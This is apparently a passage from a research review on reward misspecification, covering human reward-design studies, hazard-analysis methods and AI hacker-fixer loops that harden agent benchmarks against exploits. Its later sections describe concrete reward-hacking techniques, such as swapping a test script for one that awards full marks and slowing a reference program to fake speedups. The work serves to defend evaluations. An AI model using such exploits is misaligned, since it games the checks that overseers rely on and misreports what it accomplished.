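Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of 22) overfitted their rewards to their choice of algorithm or settings. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. The researchers counted a submitted reward as overfitted if a reward the same participant had rejected did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was low, an average of four extra steps without hunger out of 200, but some differences were much larger. With one algorithm, a participant's rejected reward led to about 28 steps without hunger per round, and the submitted one to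 0.2.

A separate experiment shows that careless design isn't the only cause of this problem. The team trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then repeated the ranking after changing only the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. A reviewer who knows the reward function but not the learning algorithm and its settings therefore lacks information needed to predict what a real agent will do.

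### Choosing the right video

Reading a reward function may be easier than writing one. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested 15 people recruited online who were not AI experts. They saw a table of points for a simple task and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour that the points would produce. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car that had to charge its battery. Participants chose correctly 91.1% of the time (41 of 45 answers), against 33% for guessing. When the objective was instead a list of facts that should be true at the end, they were right 93.3% of the time.

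Another 15 people watched a behaviour and had to write an objective that would produce it. Only 47% of their reward functions and 18% of their lists of facts were correct. The lists were often wrong because they included something that was true for only part of the behaviour. With clearer videos, these figures rose to 67% and 73%, though only five people took part in that version.

The 91% is weak evidence that people can foresee exploits. Rani and colleagues showed participants only correct objectives, so they never had to notice that a reward would produce something its designer didn't want. Participants also chose from three videos instead of coming up with the behaviour themselves. The owner of the cleaning robot might easily pick out a video of the robot dragging a rug over the dirt as the one that scores well, but never think of it unprompted. The tasks had no random events and no way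 for an agent to go round in circles collecting points, as the boat did in CoastRunners. A demonstration beforehand had also shown participants how points add up to a total, which most of the experts in the grid experiment hadn't considered. Testing foresight would require giving people a flawed reward and asking them to describe the highest-scoring behaviour themselves.

### Watching the optimizer instead

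Designers can avoid some of these problems by running an optimizer on the reward and watching what it does, but they then have to find the situations in which a flaw would show. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for such situations. The task is to steer a simulated car into the leftmost lane, past other cars and traffic cones. The designer sets the weights of six features, such as speed, progress towards the lane and distance from obstacles, and the program calculates the best route under those weights.

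The program treats the designer's weights only as a clue to what the designer wants. Suppose two sets of weights produce equally good driving on every road so far, but on a new road one makes the car brake and the other makes it squeeze through a gap. The designer's reaction to the new road would show which set is closer to what the designer wants. The program keeps many candidate sets of weights and proposes the road that should rule out the most of them.

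Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution revised their rewards over four rounds. For comparison, they also worked with roads chosen at random and with roads that looked difficult because cars and cones were close. He and Dragan then counted unwanted behaviours, such as collisions and leaving the road, on roads the experts hadn't seen. The rewards the experts had revised with the program's help produced the fewest.

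Some of the most useful roads looked easy. On one, the car crashed even though there were only two other vehicles. On others, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules that He and Dragan had written to detect bad driving. The experts rated these roads among the most revealing, so a search for rule violations alone would have missed failures that people recognised once they saw them.

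The program assumes, however, that some combination of the features produces good driving everywhere. It is good at exposing bad weights, but the designer has to notice and add anything important the reward lacks, such as passenger comfort. The experts also never had to predict an exploit. They saw what the optimizer did and corrected it, which is useful before deployment but doesn't show how well they could have judged the reward by reading it.

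In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh study systems that automate most of this cycle for simulated robots. A language model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model uses the results to write better ones. The researchers tested 30 ways of improving the process, some from earlier papers and some their own. Only four clearly helped, so expert intuition was a poor guide here too.

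In one set of the paper's experiments, a program checked before training whether each candidate reward gave more points to an expert demonstration than to random movement. This automated version of the preference check for driving rewards rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and the researchers dropped it. Almost any reward written for a task will score an expert above random movement. The driving check caught seven of nine rewards because it compared two trips that driving rewards often rank in the wrong order.

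Comparing a new reward with the benchmark's own was no better at predicting how well the trained policies did. A measure of the difference between the two rewards, which ignores harmless shaping, correlated with performance at only −0.08 and 0.08 across two sets of tasks.

The supplied rewards had flaws of their own, and trained agents exploited them. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, the researchers examined 67 recordings of policies that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the target reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and these earned comparable rewards, which shows that the loophole is in the reward and not just a quirk of training. However, there were only two raters, who also wrote the paper, and a gait that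 looks unnatural may still count as walking. A clearer case is a policy for scratching a patient's itch, which scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

Watching video also has limits, because such a force isn't visible. The raters' judgments of success had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple tasks, such as pressing a button, but 0.36 on tasks that involved caring for a patient.

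### Loopholes found by reading a verifier

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) showed that an expert can find real loopholes by reading code. It audited two benchmarks for AI agents that developers also use for training. In AppWorld, agents use simulated everyday apps, and in WorkArena, they fill in forms in ServiceNow's business software. Abrich read the verifiers, altered correct solutions slightly in ways he thought the verifiers might miss, and ran the results. A separate check of the stored data confirmed whether each change had happened.

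One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker got two, and the tests still passed. The tests matched requests to coworkers by name, which merged the duplicate with the original, and never counted the requests. He repeated the last action in 48 tasks built from 16 templates. In 11 templates, this added nothing to the data. Of the other five, the tests caught the duplicate in three and missed it in two.

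The WorkArena loophole is harder to see. The verifier checks the fields the agent should fill in and relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to other fields. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the script's record. When Abrich ran the verifier once, after submission, it accepted all 36 forms with an unrequested entry. When it ran after every entry, it caught the extra entry if the agent made it first. It still gave full reward in all eight cases where the extra entry came last and was typed text or a link to another record. Abrich thinks the script detects such entries only when the agent leaves the field, which in these cases happens at submission.

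He repaired both loopholes. In AppWorld, a test that counts new records rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct solutions. Once he stored WorkArena's record outside the page, its test rejected all 12 altered forms and accepted all 12 correct ones.

The audit gives no figure for coverage, because nobody has searched these verifiers thoroughly for other loopholes. There is at least one more, which Abrich noticed when he ran the repaired AppWorld tests on 13 older agent runs that had passed the original tests. An agent asked to add songs to a queue had also started playing music, and both versions of the tests accepted this.

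Abrich trained no agents, so the work doesn't show whether training would lead them to use these loopholes. Three published training methods use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes the three versions of the dinner task. Under all three methods, sending a duplicate request earns the same full reward as the correct solution, whereas the exploit in the toy model won because it scored higher than honest solutions. Training would therefore not push an agent to start sending duplicates, or to stop if it already did.

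Agents sometimes repeat themselves without any encouragement. AppWorld's developers released records of earlier runs, and in 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request, the agent made the same request twice. At least six of these left two identical requests in the data. But none of the 89 runs that passed the tests contained a repeat. The runs also come from different tasks than the ones with the loophole, so they don't show how often agents would send duplicates in those. Abrich suggests training one policy with the original tests and another with the repaired ones, using the same amount of computing power, and counting the duplicates each produces.

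## Premortems, failure mode analysis and software inspection

Abrich's audit found real loopholes, but nobody knows how many it missed. For decades, hospitals, chemical companies and software developers have listed possible failures in advance. Researchers have sometimes checked those lists against real accidents, known defects or a second team's list, which gives a rough idea of how much careful reviewers overlook.

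Most failures in these fields differ from exploits because no optimizer was searching for them. A nurse who forgets a dose isn't looking for a gap in the hospital's procedures. If staff remove six of ten equally common hazards, accidents should fall by about 60%. But if designers close six of ten loopholes, a strong agent may switch to one of the other four. Designers of reward functions do have the advantage that they can watch an optimizer in simulation, whereas engineers can't burst an ammonia tank to test it.

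No published study appears to have had people predict exploits in an AI reward function or environment, whether by one of these procedures, by brainstorming or by red-teaming, and then compared their predictions with the exploits that agents later found. The evidence from other fields is therefore only an analogy.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, held before a project starts, the leader explains the plan and asks everyone to imagine that it has failed badly. People spend a few minutes independently writing down reasons for the failure, then take turns reading them out until the leader has a complete list. The planners use the list to strengthen the plan.

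The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem partly because people keep doubts to themselves. McDermott (2023) describes a class in which Klein let the participants read the agenda and then asked for comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained them away, and nobody spoke.

Collins, in *The premortem*, quotes Klein's well-known claim that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Klein based this on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which found that people gave more reasons for a hypothetical event when they treated the outcome as certain. A hypothetical event has no true cause to compare the reasons with, so the study found a gain in the number of reasons, not their accuracy, and doesn't support the word "correctly". Extra reasons could still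 improve coverage if some are right, though precision may fall.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. As Collins describes it, 178 university students assessed a plan for dealing with H1N1 flu under five conditions. A premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After students proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is useful if the students had been too optimistic, but it doesn't show that they identified the plan's real weaknesses. *Improving Planning*, a thesis that tested premortems with Army cadets, likewise describes the benefits as less overconfidence and more reasons why a plan might fail.

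In devil's advocacy, one person is assigned to raise objections. The group drafts a plan, the advocate attacks its assumptions, and the group revises it. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic also argues for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both techniques had improved group performance in past research, compared with expert-based approaches without such conflict. This is only indirect evidence about finding loopholes, because a group can make a better decision without having listed more of the ways it could go wrong.

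### Two hospital teams, one process

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) came to hospitals from the aerospace and car industries. A team of people with different jobs draws a chart of every step in a process and lists the ways each step could fail, with the causes and effects. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and recommends changes that address the failures with the highest numbers first.

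In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams from different hospitals in the same English health trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into similar steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures, about a third of each list, appeared on both.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared the lists with 22 incidents staff had reported. Thirteen (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two involved prescribing the drug by the wrong route and seven were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the database.

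The 59% resembles a coverage figure, but it doesn't measure prediction, because the incidents happened in the three years before the analyses. Team members could have known about some of these incidents, which makes the missing category more surprising. The sample is also small, and staff presumably don't report every failure.

The priority numbers were even less reliable than the lists. The teams' estimates of how often failures happened had little relation to how often staff reported them. The formula also multiplies rankings as if they were quantities. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 3 × 8 × 8 = 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first total but only 24 to the second.

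Two methods also produced different lists of risks in a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had five staff use a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours, including lunch. Five others with similar jobs spent two hours on a structured brainstorm, with facilitators asking questions at each step such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" The same facilitators ran both sessions from the same chart. FMEA produced 72 risks and the brainstorm 61, and fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. Neither list overlapped much with what the service had already learned from investigating incidents, interviewing staff and holding board meetings.

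The brainstorm produced more than twice as many risks per hour, so a team with little time might do better with several short reviews by different people than with a single long review. However, there was no check on how many of the risks on either group's list were real.

Even deciding whether two people have predicted the same failure takes judgment. One of the groups listed "Unaware of patient transport needs", while the other listed a more general failure to notice patients' special requirements. Two of the researchers matched the lists independently, and their agreement was only moderate (0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They added a category for partial matches and settled the rest by discussion. Calculating the coverage of a loophole review requires the same kind of judgment.

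### Guide words in chemical plants

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is designed to make reviewers consider failures they wouldn't think of unprompted. Engineers at the British company ICI developed it, and it became standard after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team divides the plant into sections and states what each one should do. It then combines quantities such as flow or temperature with a fixed set of guide words to produce possible deviations. For each deviation, the team discusses causes, consequences and safeguards, and recommends changes.

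The same words can describe deviations in CoastRunners, the boat-racing game.

| Guide word | Water in a pipe | Boat in CoastRunners |
|---|---|---|
| No | No flow | Hits no targets |
| More | Flow too high | Hits the same targets again and again |
| Reverse | Water flows backwards | Goes the wrong way round |
| Part of | Only some of the water arrives | Covers only part of the course |

In a plant, the team asks whether each deviation is dangerous. A reviewer of a reward function could instead ask whether each deviation raises the score, and the guide word "more" would then lead the reviewer to the lagoon where the boat circled. This is easy to see with hindsight, and the guide words help only with quantities the reviewer has thought to list. Mocellin and colleagues warn that the formal structure gives teams false confidence that the analysis is comprehensive.

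Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, tried to measure how comprehensive such studies are. They collected descriptions of 69 incidents, most of them from seven Finnish plants, and judged which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified. By their judgment, the methods would have identified 55% of the factors overall, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Suokas and Pyy already knew how each incident had happened, so hindsight may have made these figures too high.

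Accident investigations show what hazard analyses missed. *A New Semi-Automated HAZID Method for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios* (Park, Bansod and colleagues, 2017) cites Kaszniak's review of 46 reports on serious American chemical accidents, 21 of which were directly connected with hazard analysis. In nine of those cases, nobody had done an analysis. In eight, the analysis had ignored lessons from the past, and in four it had left out a credible accident scenario. Pasman and Rogers also write in *HAZOP* that many accidents followed scenarios that the earlier analysis had never considered.

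Like the stories about evolved creatures, these counts leave out the problems that reviewers found and removed, so they can't show what share of hazards HAZOP finds. They do show that companies often skip the review. Hospitals also have trouble completing reviews. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that over six months, staff completed only 8 of 19 proposed analyses and dropped 7 for lack of time.

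Teams agree more about which serious accidents are possible than about how likely they are. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia storage site. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events. They agreed much more than in the hospitals, perhaps because they shared documents and assumptions, and because a storage site can release a large amount of ammonia in only a limited number of ways. However, comparing the teams could not reveal an event that all seven had missed. Their frequency estimates varied enormously, ranging from once in about 270 years to once in about 7 million years for a break in the connection between a truck and the unloading arm.

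If the same is true of reward functions, experts might agree that a loophole exists but disagree about whether an agent will find it. A low estimate can also go out of date, as happened at ExxonMobil's Fawley site in England. *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) reports that repeated HAZOPs there found fewer and fewer medium and high risks. Kenny, who works for the company, thinks this is because earlier rounds had dealt with them, but the same pattern would appear if the method kept missing the same hazards.

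When a Fawley team studied operating data instead, it found eight medium risks on one unit. An earlier assessment had considered the hazard of a tower overfilling and rated the risk as low. Since then, unplanned shutdowns had become common, and the extra restarts had raised the estimated frequency of overfilling about tenfold. A designer who leaves a known loophole open because current agents rarely find it takes a similar risk, since a stronger agent may find it more often.

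Precision figures are rare in this literature. Pasman and Rogers report that roughly 10% to 30% of the scenarios identified by an early rule-based program for automatic HAZOPs were correct and useful, although other developers claim much better results. Such low precision can be acceptable if checking a false alarm takes little effort, as it often does for a test suite that a reviewer can run.

### Reading software from different perspectives

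In software inspection, people read requirements, designs or code without running anything and record the defects they find. Experimenters can measure coverage better here than in a hospital or a chemical plant, because they can use documents whose defects they already know.

The simplest approach is to let inspectors read however they like. A checklist gives them common defects to look for. Perspective-based reading assigns each inspector the role of someone who will use the document, along with a task to carry out. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) gives the example of an inspector who acts as a tester and works out how to generate test cases from the requirements. This should make it hard to overlook a requirement that is too vague to test.

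Checklists have done little to help reviewers find defects. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no significant difference between checklists and unguided reading in defects found, effort or false alarms. It cites two earlier experiments on requirements documents that also found no difference in detection. In one of them, by Porter and Votta, readers who followed specific scenarios found more faults than those who used checklists or read unguided.

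The evidence for assigned perspectives is better but mixed. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) cites an experiment by Basili and colleagues in which professional developers found significantly more defects in requirements when they read from assigned perspectives than when they used other techniques. Two replications and an experiment with 50 students supported that result. But the 2009 study cites an experiment on design diagrams in which checklist readers found 70% of the defects and perspective-based readers found 69%, although the checklist readers took longer. Perspectives may help more with requirements written in ordinary language than with diagrams.

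Reviewers of a reward function could ask one reader to play an agent that cares only about points and describe the behaviour that would earn the most. This might have helped the participants in Booth and colleagues' grid experiment, most of whom judged each state separately. A checklist of known flaws would probably help less with a new kind of exploit, such as ChatGPT's goblins.

Even at the better of these detection rates, a review misses about three defects in ten. If two reviews each found 70% of the defects and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 91%. But reviewers with the same training and documents tend to miss the same defects, so a second review usually adds less than that.

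### Estimating what every reviewer missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software inspectors use the same capture-recapture method for defects. If one reviewer finds a flaws, a second finds b, and c of the flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

a × b / c.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about a third of all the flaws. If 10 flaws are about a third of the total, there are about 30. Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 have not been found.

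This calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to see. If some flaws are harder to see, the estimate tends to be too low. Suppose a reward function has 60 flaws, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 40 hard ones.

| | Flaws | Found by each reviewer, on average | Found by both, on average |
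|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Hard | 40 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 60 | 12 | 5.1 |

With these averages, the formula gives 12 × 12 / 5.1, or about 28 flaws, when there are 60. The reviewers have seen about 19, so they would expect about 9 more, but 41 remain. The estimate is too low because nearly all the overlap comes from the easy flaws, which makes the reviewers look better at finding flaws than they are.

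Reviewers who discuss their findings before writing their lists will also overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Assigning reviewers different perspectives can cause the opposite error. If one reads only the scoring code and another only the simulator, they may have few findings in common because they looked in different places, and the formula will then overestimate the total, or give no answer if they have none in common.

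For the two hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures. The teams listed 83 different ones, or 56% of that estimate. Their lists covered a similar share of reported incidents (59%), but 22 incidents are too few to confirm the estimate. The estimate counts every failure the teams named, whether or not it could really happen, and it is probably too low if other failures were as hard for both teams to think of as omitted doses.

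Once designers have repaired the flaws in a reward function that are easy to find, the hard ones matter most, because a strong optimizer can keep searching long after the reviewers have stopped. Suppose two reviewers of the hide-and-seek game had read only its scoring rule and found the same five flaws. The formula would estimate a total of 5 × 5 / 5 = 5 flaws, leaving none to find. Box surfing would still have been possible, because it depended on the simulator, not the scoring rule.

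## AI attackers used to repair tests in advance

Unlike a human reviewer, an AI attacker can keep looking for loopholes for as long as someone pays for it, and it can show that a loophole is real by using it. Closing the loophole without rejecting correct solutions is harder. When Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block its own exploits on SWE-bench Verified, most of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the reference fix. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) divide the work among a hacker model that attacks the verifier, a fixer model that repairs it, and a solver model that checks that honest solutions still pass.

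### How many terminal tasks are hackable

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on tasks from five benchmarks, and the dataset that resulted. In these tasks an agent works through a command line, for example to configure a server or recover a file. The researchers told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass the tests without doing the tasks, and didn't let them read the verifiers. After more than 40,000 trials, the researchers picked 395 promising tasks and attacked them again, which produced 3,632 successful exploits. An AI judge separated the exploits from honest solutions. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand on 49 tasks and found no false alarms.

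One task was to write a program that reads a disk's diagnostic data and reports its health. The test files had names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd", so an agent wrote a program that ignored the data and used the names instead. Another task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents passed it with three different exploits, so a designer who blocked one would have left two others. They installed fake packages, ran a dummy process, or replaced the program that lists screen sizes with one that printed the expected answer.

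Three papers report the same 3,632 exploits but give different counts of hackable tasks. The latest is *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026). SETA, the largest of the five benchmarks, consists of automatically generated tasks.

| Source | Tasks attacked | Hackable | Hackable in SETA | Hackable elsewhere | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
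|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues (April) | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues (June) | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues (October) | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

The five benchmarks have 1,968 tasks, but they share some, and removing 108 duplicates leaves 1,860. The June paper's count of hackable tasks excludes duplicates but its total includes them, so the hackable rate it reports as 16% should be about 17%.

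The numbers of hackable tasks are harder to reconcile. The difference between June and October comes entirely from benchmarks other than SETA, where the count doubled from 85 to 171, and neither paper explains why. The October paper can't have counted every promising task from the first stage, because there were only 395 of those. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is widely used to test new models, one paper's figure is 15% of tasks and the other's is 53%, also without explanation.

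### The hacker-fixer loop

In each round, the hacker is given the task and told to pass the verifier without doing it. It gets up to three tries and sees a summary of its failures before each retry. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust against this hacker. If one succeeds, the fixer studies a record of the attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. The solver then attempts the task honestly. If the solver passes, the repair stays and the hacker attacks the new version. Otherwise, the loop discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong. Each task goes through at most ten rounds.

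Zhong and colleagues add two aids. The first is to let the hacker read the verifier, which an agent in training normally can't do. Its value is clearest on KernelBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes code for a graphics chip and earns a score of

reference program's time / submitted program's time.

A hacker that had read the verifier cheated by slowing down the reference program, rather than by the more obvious method of making the submitted program look faster. It found the reference program in memory and made it run useless calculations, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Informed hackers in the loop used this exploit twice. Hackers without access to the verifier never used it in 49 attempts, though that result is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Reading the verifier probably made the exploit much easier to find, but as Zhong and colleagues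 point out, an uninformed hacker could have had the same idea by thinking about the speedup formula.

The second aid is a shared store of repairs. Tasks in the same benchmark often use the same scoring code, so a fixer can pass a repair from one task to the others. The final verifier for KernelBench's first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

### A weaker model repairs and a stronger one attacks

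To test foresight, Zhong and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash both hack and fix verifiers, then measured how often the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro could hack the repaired verifiers without reading them. Flash never saw Pro's attacks, so a fall in Pro's success rate shows how well Flash had anticipated them. They also gave Pro descriptions of exploits that other people had published and told it to carry them out.

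| Benchmark | Attempt | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 attacks | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro uses documented exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro solves honestly | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro uses documented exploits | 50% | 39% |
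| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro solves honestly | 76% | 65% |

The zeros on KernelBench all come from one well-repaired verifier. The loop ran on up to 100 tasks, but these tasks share that verifier, and the team measured the results on a single task, multiplying two matrices.

The loop also needed the team's help to produce that verifier. To save computing time, the team had used a stored reference solution in place of a solver model. The stored solution never called the standard function for loading custom code, which the task's own instructions recommend, so the check didn't detect that the fixer had blocked that function. The loop's final verifier rejected every honest solution from both models. The team then showed the fixer an honest program that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This raised the pass rate for honest attempts to 98% for Gemini and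 92% for Opus, while attack success stayed at zero.

Attack success can be misleading on its own. At the fifth iteration, in the middle of the run, none of Gemini's own attacks worked, but no honest solution passed either. When the team relaxed that version in the same way, honest solutions passed 98% of the time and attack success rose to 61%. The shared store also brought back a fault that had been fixed. A fixer noticed that honest programs were failing and corrected the code, but two rounds later the loop had copied the faulty version back from other tasks.

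Terminal-Bench is a better test because its 77 tasks have different verifiers and a real solver model checked each repair. The repairs cut Gemini's success rate by more than half but weakened the documented exploits much less. Human researchers had found all eight of these exploits, most of which replace a program that the tests rely on. In the most effective one, the agent leaves a program running in the background that waits for the test script to appear and swaps it for one that awards full marks. The repairs reduced this exploit's success rate only from 87% to 73%. After the repairs, 92% of the repaired tasks were still vulnerable to at least one of the eight exploits.

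When the team ran the loop with a hacker that couldn't read the verifiers, the documented exploits worked slightly more often after the repairs than before. Zhong and colleagues think the fixer added new scripts that these exploits could hijack, and didn't defend against such attacks because the hacker never tried them.

The two Gemini models probably produce similar attacks and miss the same ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem if the agent in training is from the same generation as the hacker, since the agent will miss those attacks too. That seems right for such an agent, but the documented exploits came from people who thought differently from either model, and the repairs did poorly against those exploits.

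### Moving the tests out of the agent's reach

An agent can hijack a program that the tests rely on only if it can alter the computer on which the tests run. Wang and colleagues found that patches can't easily make up for that access. They had an AI agent attack and patch ten benchmarks, and the patches stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when the agent attacked again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four already had safer designs, and three rounds of patching brought the success rate on each below 10%. Terminal-Bench, which wasn't among the four, ran its agents and tests in a shared environment, so a new attack could get around each patch.

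Zeng and colleagues therefore changed the design before starting the loop. When an agent finishes, their system copies a short list of files into a fresh environment and runs the tests there. The system makes this list by running the reference solution and recording which files change. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then ran the hacker-fixer loop for up to 15 rounds, and the hacker read the verifier throughout. The fixer could edit the tests and shorten the list of files.

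Three stronger models then attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three tries at each. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful. The table shows the share of its attempts that succeeded. In an informed attack, it could read the current verifier.

| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Uninformed attacks | Documented exploits | Informed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
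| Tests moved to a fresh environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Then a single repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Or 2 rounds of the loop | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Or 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| Or 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Moving the tests accounts for about two thirds of the fall in uninformed attacks and most of the fall in documented exploits. When the team ran the loop without moving the tests, the documented exploits still worked 82% of the time. A designer can decide to move the tests without foreseeing a particular exploit, because it's enough to know that an agent shouldn't be able to touch whatever grades it.

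Against an informed attacker, nearly all of the improvement came from the loop, and very little came from moving the tests. Opus 5 could still exploit 73 of the 102 tasks after reading the repaired verifiers, compared with 18 when it couldn't read them. So most of these tasks still had a loophole, and the repairs had mainly made the loopholes harder to find.

The same was true on KernelBench, where a somewhat stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, repaired the tests for 53 tasks. The success rate of Opus 5's uninformed attacks fell from 93.1% to zero, but that of its informed attacks fell only from 98.1% to 81.1%. The zeros in the June paper also came from attackers that couldn't read the verifier, so they too are weak evidence that no loopholes remained.

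Repair worked much better when the in-loop hacker could read the verifier. Without that access, after 15 rounds of repair, Opus 5's uninformed attacks still succeeded 25.8% of the time and its informed attacks 91.2%. Similarly, a person who reviews a proxy with only the task description is likely to miss loopholes that the scoring code would reveal, even if the agent will never see that code.

### One repair or many rounds

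For the single repair in the table, the hacker first collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task, and the fixer then dealt with them all at once. Fifteen rounds did clearly better than the single repair against every type of attack. But they cost roughly $153 for 105 tasks, compared with $25, so Zeng and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Two rounds also beat the single repair, which suggests that the extra spending doesn't fully explain the improvement.

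A hacker that attacks only the original verifier can't find loopholes that a repair creates or uncovers. In one KernelBench task, which asked for a fast way to average numbers, a hacker returned correct answers during the correctness check and zeros during the timed runs. The fixer made the verifier check every timed answer. The timed runs all used the same input, so the hacker then calculated the answer once and returned a stored copy. The fixer gave each run a new input. The next three attacks failed, and the loop labelled the task robust. Opus 5 still found another exploit. It moved the calculation to the computer's main processor, where the graphics chip's timer didn't record it.

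The label "robust" therefore means only that a particular hacker failed three times in a row. If a hacker has a 20% chance of finding a remaining exploit on each independent try, the task will still be labeled robust about 51% of the time (0.8³).

Later rounds also bring smaller gains. Between rounds 5 and 15, uninformed attacks fell by one percentage point in total. Informed attacks fell by about one point per round, so a designer worried mainly about well-informed attackers has more reason to run more rounds.

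### The cost to honest solutions

In June, the repairs to Terminal-Bench reduced Gemini's honest success rate by 11 percentage points, a drop too large to be due to chance. For example, in a task about fixing a statistical program, the fixer added a test that compared some of the program's calculations with a reference. The test stopped hackers from faking the results, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different, reasonable method. Training an agent on such a task would penalise it for good work.

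The October version reduced honest success much less. On Terminal-Bench, the honest success rates of all three stronger models stayed within about two points of their original levels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to three checks on every repair. A model reviews the repair for changes to the task's requirements, stored honest solutions must pass again, and a new solver attempts the task without having seen the verifier or the reference solution. When the team removed all three checks, Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. The success rate of its informed attacks also fell, from 63.1% to 57.5%, so the checks slightly weaken protection but prevent a much larger loss of honest success.

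The stored solutions couldn't do this job alone. In an image classification task, a repair passed all 11, but the list was missing a file that a new solver's program needed. The new solver failed, so the loop rejected the repair and the fixer added the file.

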